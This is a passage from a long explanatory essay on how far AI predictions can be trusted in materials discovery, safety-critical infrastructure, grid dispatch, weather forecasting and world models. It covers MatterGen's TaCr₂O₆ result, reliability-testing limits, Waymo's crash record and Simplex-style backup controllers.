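A-Lab's failures also show how hard it is to refute a prediction by experiment. Only 30% of its 353 recipes produced their targets. Reactions were too slow for 11 of the 17 compounds it never made. When the researchers reground some of the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets. They attributed only three failures to errors in the calculations. If they had tried only one recipe per compound, they would have wrongly rejected many good predictions.

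One way to save this effort is to predict which crystals a laboratory can make. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) recommends filtering generated crystals with a program that ranks them by how likely they are to have a workable recipe. The program was trained on crystals that chemists have made and on apparently stable ones that they haven't made. But some of the second group may be unmade only because nobody has tried, so the program may rank crystals with familiar chemistry too high.

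### MatterGen's laboratory test

Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate 8,192 candidate crystals for each of four target values of the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. Filters for novelty, stability and other criteria reduced the 32,768 candidates to 75. Experts chose four of these, and the laboratory succeeded in making one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium (TaCr₂O₆).

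One success in four attempts says little about the underlying success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 80%. The measurement also leaves room for doubt. The target was 200 gigapascals (GPa), and Zeni and colleagues reported a result within 20% of it. Their four measurements averaged 158 GPa, which is 21% too low. They used the highest, 169 GPa, because the powder sample was probably not fully compact. They had not measured the bulk modulus K directly but had calculated it from the sample's stiffness under a tiny indenter, E, with the formula

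K = E / (3(1 − 2ν)),

where ν is the Poisson ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when someone stretches it. They took ν to be 0.30 from a DFT calculation. If it were really 0.25, the same stiffness would give a bulk modulus of only about 135 GPa.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argued that TaCr₂O₆ was not new. Chemists had first reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971. That oxide was in the collection Zeni and colleagues used to check novelty, and three ordered versions of it were in MatterGen's training data. TaCr₂O₆ has two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, a ratio nobody had reported before, but Juelsholt regards it as just another point in a known series of mixtures.

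Juelsholt also reanalysed the X-ray data. The original analysis had treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. After allowing for realistic motion, Juelsholt estimated about 1.3 chromium atoms per tantalum atom, which is closer to the known compound than to MatterGen's design. The known compound's bulk modulus is 181 GPa, so it would have been a better answer to the original request. Juelsholt acknowledges that the new estimate may be wrong too, because Zeni and colleagues did not describe their instrument in enough detail. He recommends measuring the sample again.

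The criticism is convincing for this sample. It also shows how easily a doubtful result can spread, since *Artificial Intelligence and Generative Models for Materials Discovery* had already listed the oxide as experimentally validated. But MatterGen also generated more than 2,000 crystals that chemists had already made but that were not in its training data, which is better evidence that it can propose materials a laboratory could make. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions, apart from some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had acknowledged were probably disordered.

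MatterGen can also save a good deal of calculation. Limited to 180 DFT calculations, Zeni and colleagues used it to find 106 new, stable structures with a predicted bulk modulus above 400 GPa. With the same limit, they found 40 by screening existing candidates.

*Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) tested whether an older method, swapping the elements in known crystals and letting the atoms settle, could have produced the crystals that generative models proposed. The models added little for highly symmetric crystals and more for those of low symmetry. But predicting an ordered arrangement of atoms for a material that is actually disordered also lowers the predicted crystal's symmetry. The structures that look most original may therefore also most need a check for disorder.

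### When a mostly wrong shortlist is good enough

Suppose a model proposes 100,000 crystals and 1% of them are stable. A filter passes 90% of the stable ones and 5% of the unstable ones:

| | Proposed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1,000 | 900 |
| Unstable | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 crystals on the shortlist, about 15%, are stable. The filter is still valuable because a laboratory picking crystals at random would have to try 100 on average to find a stable one from the original list, but only six or seven from the shortlist. The filter also discards 100 stable crystals, which hardly matters if the other 900 are enough to keep the laboratory busy. This calculation assumes that the laboratory can make any stable crystal at the first attempt, and A-Lab's record suggests that it would actually need several times as many attempts.

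A second filter with the same error rates would raise the stable share to 77% if its errors were independent of the first filter's. But a learned model's errors are not independent of errors in the DFT calculations it was trained on. If both treat a disordered crystal as ordered, the second filter will not catch the mistake. *Physics-Informed and Knowledge-Driven Generative AI for Autonomous Discovery* (2026) reports that few generated crystals survive increasingly demanding checks, and it measures the value of generative AI by how well it prioritises candidates, not by how many it produces.

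Proteins are also much easier to generate than to test. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes proteins that its general-purpose models designed to bind to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound in laboratory tests, according to a UA.News summary of a *Nature* news report. At that rate, a laboratory needs to test about nine designs for each one that binds, and testing 20 independent designs gives it a 90% chance of finding at least one.

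An 11% hit rate is therefore high enough to be useful. The rate describes the whole process, though, including the specialised models that helped supply the protein sequences and choose which designs to test. It is also an average, so a laboratory with a difficult target might need many more tests. A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine, because it may be toxic, break down in the blood or have no effect on the disease.

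### Certifying an implant or a turbine blade

A regulator who certified everything on the crystal shortlist would approve 4,950 unstable materials. For 99.9% of the approved materials to be stable, the filter could pass no more than about one in 110,000 unstable crystals, instead of one in 20. Even that would not be enough to ensure safety, because a part made from a stable crystal can still be dangerous.

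A turbine blade spends thousands of hours under load in hot gas, where it can slowly stretch, oxidise or crack. A hip implant can corrode and release metal into the surrounding tissue. The DFT calculation describes a small, perfect, repeating cell, but cracks often start at pores, scratches and the boundaries between grains. Zeni and colleagues note that a superhard material must resist shear as well as compression, and that a magnet must keep working at its operating temperature.

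Engineers therefore have to test the finished material, made by the same process the factory will use. *AP‐Lab*, a description of an automated pilot plant, warns that small deviations in the amount or concentration of an ingredient can greatly change a product's surface chemistry and performance. A good result from a few grams of powder may not hold for a tonne, or for the same recipe with another supplier's ingredients.

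These tests work the same way whether the idea for an alloy came from a generative model, a chemist or an accident. A high error rate in the initial proposals makes the search more expensive, but it does not make the certified part less safe. Letting a model's prediction replace one of the later tests would be dangerous, for example if a predicted fatigue life were accepted because measuring it would take two years.

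### What materials researchers leave out

Replacing a test with a prediction requires good evidence about the model. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (Amirian, Dale and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers and gave each one point for every property it addressed from a list of seven: generalisability, interpretability, fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and stability. The median score was five.

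Fairness here includes avoiding bias towards particular classes of materials. Only five of the 31 papers that used Bayesian methods, which combine prior knowledge with new data, discussed fairness directly. This is a serious gap if a model has learned mostly from oxides and a laboratory wants to use it for alloys. The review is inconsistent about what the other papers omitted most often. Its abstract gives interpretability, but its main text gives stability, which means that a model reaches an equivalent result when researchers retrain it with slightly different settings.

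Amirian and colleagues also warn that different methods of uncertainty quantification can give different estimates of uncertainty for the same prediction. A common method is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. But the disagreement may reflect how sensitive the models are to their training rather than how uncertain the data are.

The scores are a rough guide, since a paper earned a point for addressing a property, however well it did so. Amirian and colleagues also chose papers that used experimental data to validate their models, so the wider field may score lower. A paper could score seven out of seven without reporting how many of its predicted materials a laboratory had tried to make, or how many of those attempts had failed.

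## Whether rare failures in infrastructure can be ruled out in advance

Engineers cannot test a national power grid until it breaks, as they can a turbine blade. They can record a control system's failures in use, but the worst failures are supposed to be so rare that a lifetime of records would not be enough to show how often they happen.

### How rare a failure has to be

In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less excessive than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, the target still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also cite a safety processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours.

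The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for industrial control. If a system works continuously, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows less than one in 100 million hours. For emergency systems that act no more than once a year, the levels instead limit the share of emergencies in which the system fails, from one in ten at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4.

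### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after n hours without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than

3/n.

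Testers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours.

| Target | Highest permitted rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Level 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| Level 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
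| Level 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| Aircraft function | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to reach three billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives a similar calculation, made at NASA, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

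Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. They asked what someone with no other information about a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the observer would need to have seen 19,000 hours without a failure.

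Fixing the faults that testing reveals does little to rule out rare failures, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed one bug after another. They estimated that, for one program, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the reliability target would take another 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

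The limit is much less severe for moderate targets. Testers can show that an emergency shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies by simulating 3,000 realistic ones, which may take only days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure software reliability where they can, even though they can't always do so. Otherwise they may follow a standard to the letter and miss a chance to reduce the risk.

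### Ordinary software and human operators

The calculation uses only the number of hours and the number of failures, so it applies to any system. If a grid operator works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years without a serious mistake, those 80,000 hours show only that the operator's rate of serious mistakes is probably below one in 27,000 hours, a bound too high to meet even level 1.

Conventional software has already caused a failure of this kind. In August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. It began in Ohio, where power lines touched overgrown trees while a software bug had silenced the control room's alarms. Mike Unum of GE Energy, which supplied the alarm software, told the journalist Kevin Poulsen in 2004 that the software had run for more than three million hours without anything triggering the bug. By the 3/n rule, that record was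 good evidence for a failure rate below one in a million hours. But if 100 control rooms use the same software, even a rate of one failure in a million hours means almost one failure a year among them.

Aviation regulators know they can't measure whether software meets their own standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that the billion-hour requirement excludes software faults. Regulators instead require a strict process for writing and checking the software. *Design for Validation* reports that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on computers to fly, the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

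Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that building a complex function in hardware would solve the problem, since a design complicated enough to hide faults in software will also hide them in hardware. People usually trust an old machine because engineers understand the theory behind it, changed little from earlier designs, and made it stronger than it needed to be. Unlike a bridge, which will hold 30 tonnes if it holds 40, a program that handles 40 connected power stations may still fail with 30.

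Testing has the same limit for neural networks as for conventional code, but there is less other evidence about neural networks to make up for it. An inspector can read conventional code line by line and ask why each line is there, but nobody can do that with 100 million learned weights. It would be unfair to reject a learned controller just because nobody has tested it for three billion hours, since nobody has tested the alternatives for that long either, but a buyer can reasonably ask what other evidence there is.

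### What Waymo's record covers

Road traffic is a part of infrastructure where experience accumulates quickly, because minor and moderate crashes are common. Waymo runs taxis that use learned models to interpret their surroundings and predict what other road users will do. By the end of June 2026, these taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%.

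These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025. With so many crashes, chance alone could account for only a few percentage points of the difference. Waymo (2026) says it compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts every crash regardless of fault, which sensibly avoids disputes about blame. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

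There is less evidence about more severe crashes. Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the 220 million miles it had driven by March. That is about three crashes instead of 50, or 47 fewer. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the 3/n rule to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the cars would need 275 million miles. Waymo has now driven about that far. Showing an 82% reduction in deaths would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death.

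California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, despite the company's crash record. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another car had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still called the incidents "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in the rest of the country.

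The department and Waymo were measuring different things. Waymo's figures count crashes, so they leave out a car that drives through a construction site without hitting a worker. The figures also come mostly from city streets. The company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its average over hundreds of millions of miles can therefore be excellent even if very few of those miles were driven through freeway construction at night.

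The incidents also broke two assumptions behind the 3/n rule. The rule treats failures as independent, but cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure. It also assumes the system stays the same, but Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, and the problem came back. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix may fail or introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be sure is to run the changed software for a long time. The 270 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software, so they don't all count as evidence for the latest one.

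### Proving what a small network will do

A proof can cover every case, including cases too rare to turn up in a test. A neural network is a long formula, and researchers have used this to prove facts about such networks. In the simplest common type, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose a tiny network sets the output y of a power station from the demand x, where both run from 0 to 1. It has two neurons:

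h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), and y = h₁ − h₂.

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. Bounding each neuron separately is quick. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. The verification program therefore splits the problem into two cases. When x is at most 0.5, the second neuron is off and y = x, so y is at most 0.5. When x is above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This proves that y never exceeds 0.5 at any demand, so no test is needed to show that it stays below 0.6.

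Checking a network is difficult because the number of cases can double with every neuron. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neurons that are on or off, a number with 91 digits. Good programs eliminate most of these in large groups. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used the program Reluplex to check ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Katz and colleagues proved several properties, for example that certain networks would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found a case in which one network violated a different property.

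Programs have improved a great deal since then. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, can handle some networks with millions of parameters. For networks that large, the proofs usually concern a narrow question, such as whether an image classifier keeps the same answer when every pixel changes very slightly. Such a proof is useful, but it only covers small changes to one image. The largest LLMs are also far bigger than these networks, with about a trillion parameters.

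Even with a much faster program, someone would have to write down what to prove. "The output never exceeds 0.6" can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula that defines which arrangements of cones and parked trucks count as a closed road, so a proof could not have kept Waymo's cars out of the construction site. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem with proofs about ordinary software, and companies that market energy-based models for critical systems face it too.

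### A worked case: power-grid dispatch

Power-grid dispatch is a better candidate for proof than driving because the limits on lines and power stations are already formulas. Every few minutes, a grid operator decides how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. Existing programs solve this as an optimisation problem, which can be slow for a large grid. A neural network trained on past solutions can propose an answer almost at once.

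In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Andreas Venzke and colleagues tested neural networks using a simplified model of electricity flow and test grids with up to 300 connection points. For each network, they calculated the worst violation of the grid's limits that any permitted pattern of demand could cause. It was up to ten times as large as the worst violation they found by trying many examples, so an operator who relied on such trials would have underestimated how badly some of the networks could fail. The worst cases tended to lie at the edges of the range of demand, and training the network on a wider range made them less severe.

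Simulation can also produce far more test cases than experience. If a program makes 12 dispatch decisions an hour, showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes 36 billion decisions. At a tenth of a second each, 1,000 computers could simulate them in about six weeks. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly, though they warned that checking each answer also takes time. But the result would be only as reliable as the simulation. A simulation made before the 2003 blackout would have needed to include silent alarms and overgrown trees, each occurring about as often as in reality.

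The alternative is to let the learned program make mistakes and use something simpler to stop them. The computer scientist Lui Sha called this the Simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller, a simple backup, and a switch that hands control to the backup while it can still recover. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a backup that uses the older, better understood control laws of the Boeing 747.

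Finding the right moment to switch is the hard part. Suppose a city needs 700 megawatts (MW). It imports some of this over two identical lines and gets the rest from a local gas station. Each line can carry 300 MW indefinitely and up to 500 MW for 15 minutes before it overheats. If one line fails, the other takes the whole load, and the gas station can then raise its output by 10 MW a minute to relieve it. With imports of P megawatts, bringing the surviving line back to 300 MW takes

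(P − 300)/10 minutes.

That must be no more than 15, so imports are safe up to 450 MW.

The learned program proposes importing 480 MW because imported power is cheap. Each of the two lines would carry 240 MW, which would not overload it. But if one line failed, reducing the load on the other to a safe level would take 18 minutes, and it would overheat after 15. The switch therefore rejects the proposal. The backup imports 450 MW instead and takes the other 250 MW from the gas-fired power station, which costs the city slightly more. If the switch checked only for lines that were already overloaded, it would act too late.

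The code for this check is a single comparison, so engineers can prove it correct whatever the network does, without understanding the network. The operator can also replace the network with a newer version without repeating the proof, because every proposal goes through the check.

### How much reliability a backup adds

Multiplying the failure rates of the two controllers gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. If they are, and each controller fails once in 10,000 decisions, both fail together once in 100 million. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together much more often than independence would imply. Some inputs are difficult, and an input that makes one program fail is likely to make the other fail too.

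Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later found a safer way to multiply. They considered a backup so simple that it may have no faults at all. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how this makes a high reliability claim easier to support. The probability that the whole system fails is no more than

P(the complex controller fails) × P(the backup has any fault).

A perfect backup never fails, so it doesn't matter which cases are difficult for the other controller. The second probability expresses how much the assessors doubt their own proof and inspection.

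For the dispatch program, 30,000 decisions without an unsafe proposal would suggest that it makes such proposals less than once in 10,000 decisions. At 12 decisions an hour, that test takes about three and a half months, though consecutive decisions are so alike that a careful tester would want longer. If the assessors put the chance of a fault in the backup at one in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in ten million decisions, or slightly more than one in a million hours. This is much better than either part alone, but it meets only level 1 of IEC 61508. Level 4 would require a failure rate more than 100 times lower.

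A blackout also requires a line to fail while imports are too high, so it is less likely than these figures suggest. But the two events may be connected, because a storm can bring down a line and also produce a pattern of demand that is new to the program.

The multiplication is also valid only if doubts about the two controllers are independent. They aren't if both controllers rely on the same list of line ratings and that list contains an error. In hot, still weather a line can carry less than usual, and a check that still used the 300 MW rating would approve dangerous imports. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI in infrastructure copes badly with cascading failures that go beyond the assumptions of its training, and recommend limiting its autonomy. Simple backups have a similar weakness, since the 450 MW limit protects the city when one line fails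 but not when both do.

Some systems also lack a safe action for the backup to take. A driverless car that stops in the middle of a freeway because its software can't reliably interpret the road ahead may cause a crash, whereas a power dispatch program can fall back on burning more gas.

### Weather forecasts for rare storms

Grid operators need weather forecasts to plan for wind power, peak demand and storm damage. Generative models already forecast weather well. GenCast did better than the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 comparisons, and also in separate tests on extreme heat, extreme wind and tropical cyclone tracks. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a newer generative model from Google DeepMind predicted storm paths more accurately than the main American physics-based model.

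Some extreme events have precedents, but Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues studied heat, cold and wind that broke previous records. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) compares several AI models with the European centre's physics-based forecast on these events. The physics-based forecast was more accurate, and the AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. These AI models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise its average error, which favours less extreme predictions. GenCast generates many different forecasts, and its training doesn't favour less extreme predictions in that way, so the result may not fully apply to it.

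In another experiment, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones, categories 3 to 5, from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet. The model could then no longer forecast category 5 storms. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some of them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Coveney and Highfield's claim that AI weather models cannot go beyond their training records is therefore partly right.

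The 3/n rule also applies to the forecasts. If an operator generates 50 forecasts and none contains a storm strong enough to bring down a line, the model's own probability of such a storm could still be about 6%. The operator can reduce this uncertainty by generating 1,000 forecasts, which takes much less computation with a neural network than with a physical simulation. More forecasts won't correct the model's probability if it is too low.

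### What utilities do and what governments advise

Many current uses of AI in infrastructure leave control to other systems. US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). A false warning wastes some of an engineer's time. A missed weakness is more serious, but it leaves the grid no worse off unless engineers stop looking for weaknesses themselves.

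The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and traffic signals. The guidance states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, because they can be unreliable and hallucinate.

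According to CISA, small predictive models may run close to the equipment, for example to detect an unusual vibration, while LLMs are typically used in the business offices on data exported from the plant. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. This protects against hackers and also prevents the AI system from opening a valve because of a hallucination.

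Where AI does influence the controls, CISA advises operators to set limits in advance and return to conventional automation or manual control when the system crosses them. This resembles the dispatch example, although the guidance doesn't require a proof that the fallback works. CISA also advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop. But it acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so a person is a weak safeguard for decisions that take effect within seconds, while a simple automatic override could act in time.

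CISA also warns about false alarms. In its example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. Few generators are about to fail at any one time, so even a program that seldom flags a healthy one may produce mostly false alarms. Maintenance staff may soon start ignoring every alarm. CISA therefore tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real failures occur.

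The advice is sound, but it is voluntary and sets no acceptable failure rate. CISA acknowledges that international AI standards mostly concern office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. A water company that followed every recommendation would still have to decide how much evidence was enough.

In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that utilities are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still have. They say safeguards are needed now, before the AI becomes too expensive to remove or repair. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. CISA shares this concern and recommends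 that staff keep practising manual operation.

Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs electricity, water and communications. This matters most after a large blackout, when engineers have to restart power stations in the right order and reconnect the grid piece by piece. If their instructions came from a model in a distant data centre, the data centre might have lost power too.

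## World models and energy-based models as replacements

Yann LeCun thinks nobody can build a reliable agent for a factory or a hospital from an LLM alone. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which "might be dangerous". He favours two overlapping alternatives: world models, which forecast the results of actions, and energy-based models, which search for the answer with the best score. LeCun founded AMI Labs, which develops world models, and chairs the technical research board of Logical Intelligence, which is developing an energy-based model called Kona for critical systems.

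### Choosing actions by predicting their results

*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains the design LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder turns observations, such as camera images, into numbers that represent the current state. A predictor takes that state and a possible action and forecasts the next state. A cost module scores the forecast, and a planner searches for the actions with the lowest expected cost. Engineers write part of the cost module by hand, and that part never changes. The system learns the other part, which estimates future costs.

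In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun suggested to Gamble that one application could be controlling a patient's blood sugar. The encoder might summarise the patient's glucose readings, meals and earlier insulin. For each possible dose, the predictor would forecast glucose over the next few hours. The planner would reject any dose whose forecast falls below a safe limit, such as 70 mg/dL, and choose the best remaining dose. It would plan again after the next reading, so a small error in one forecast need not ruin the treatment.

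LeCun also told Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. That is too strong, because an LLM can write a forecast for each of several actions and a program can then choose among them. It is harder to tell whether the forecasts are accurate. LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is mostly symbol manipulation, so the proofs of 2026 are consistent with his view.

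### Predicting a summary instead of every pixel

LeCun says he spent about ten years trying and failing to learn world models by predicting video pixel by pixel. In his example, a pen balanced on someone's hand will predictably fall, but nobody can predict the exact direction, so a model that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on unpredictable details. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an encoder's summary of the missing or future part of the input instead of its pixels.

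Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid patches of video and trained a model to minimise

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁,

where x is the visible part, y is the full video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The formula adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual summaries of the hidden patches.

An LLM is trained to predict words that somebody wrote, but here a neural network produces both the prediction and the target. If the encoder gave the number 7 for every video, the predictor could always answer 7 and the error would be zero. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues set the weights of E′ to a moving average of the encoder's weights instead of training E′ directly. Other methods train the encoder to produce dissimilar summaries for unrelated images.

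Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the search for such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and call current JEPA training "brittle". They replace the safeguards with a single penalty that pushes the summaries towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. A constant output has no spread, so the penalty discourages it. They also prove that, under certain conditions, this distribution is the best choice when the summaries' eventual task is unknown. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) showed that LeJEPA's summaries do not have this distribution, so the trained model does not reach the ideal described in the proof. It also showed that the penalty can be small even when the summaries are far from that ideal. LeJEPA still reached 79% on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, so the method works to a useful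 degree.

Leaving out unpredictable details makes prediction easier, but some of those details matter. A robot can ignore the position of each blade of grass, but a few white specks on a mammogram may be the first sign of cancer. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that a world model of this kind can use only the information its encoder keeps. Engineers would have to test whether the encoder for a hospital or a power grid keeps the rare signals that precede an accident.

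### Cups and boxes in two laboratories

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. To give the robot a task, they showed it a photograph of the desired result. The planner predicted the results of 800 random actions, kept the actions whose results looked most like the photograph, drew new actions near those, and repeated this ten times. The robot carried out the chosen action, looked again and made a new plan.

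They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
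| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar room, though with 20 trials a measured 80% could mean a true rate from about 56% to 94%. Oddly, the robot did much better at placing the box than at just grasping it, even though it has to grasp the box before it can place it. Chance may explain part of this, and so may the extra photographs the robot received for the placing task, which showed the intermediate steps.

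In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a diffusion model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and it never picked up and placed either object. This is the best evidence here for predicting summaries instead of pixels, but it involves only one generative model. The V-JEPA team adapted Cosmos for the purpose and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so someone with more experience of Cosmos might get better results.

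The learned predictor also has trouble with distribution shift. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well throughout their experiments. They limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they went because the predictor, like an LLM, takes its own output as input. In one test, the correct action was a movement of 10 centimetres, but the planner gave its best score to one of about 5. A robot can correct such an error with its next movement, which a doctor can't do after giving an injection.

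In the orbit experiments of Vafa and colleagues, a transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. A JEPA also learns by reducing its prediction error, so it too could learn a shortcut that works until conditions change. LeCun argues that observing the world gives a model far more varied experience than text does. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as an LLM is trained on. More varied experience should make shortcuts less common, but data on blackouts and rare diseases will still be scarce.

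### Two generators and a missing power line

V-JEPA 2's planner uses a form of energy-based inference. An energy-based model assigns a number F(x, y), called the energy, to each pair of a situation x and a possible answer y, and the program searches for the y with the lowest energy. For example, if x is a snowy road, driving slowly should have low energy and driving fast should have high energy.

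Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW). Generator A can supply up to 60 MW at $30 per megawatt-hour, and generator B can supply up to 70 MW at $20. An engineer defines the energy of a plan as its hourly cost plus $1,000 for every megawatt by which it exceeds a limit or misses the demand.

| A | B | Cost | Penalty | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 70 MW | 2,300 | 0 | 2,300 |
| 50 MW | 50 MW | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
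| 20 MW | 80 MW | 2,200 | 10,000 | 12,200 |
| 20 MW | 70 MW | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |

The search selects the first plan, the cheapest one that stays within the limits. The last two plans cost less but have far more energy, because one overloads generator B and the other leaves the city 10 MW short. This works only if the penalty is large enough. If the engineer had set it at $5 per megawatt, the lowest-energy plan would be to switch both generators off and incur a $500 penalty.

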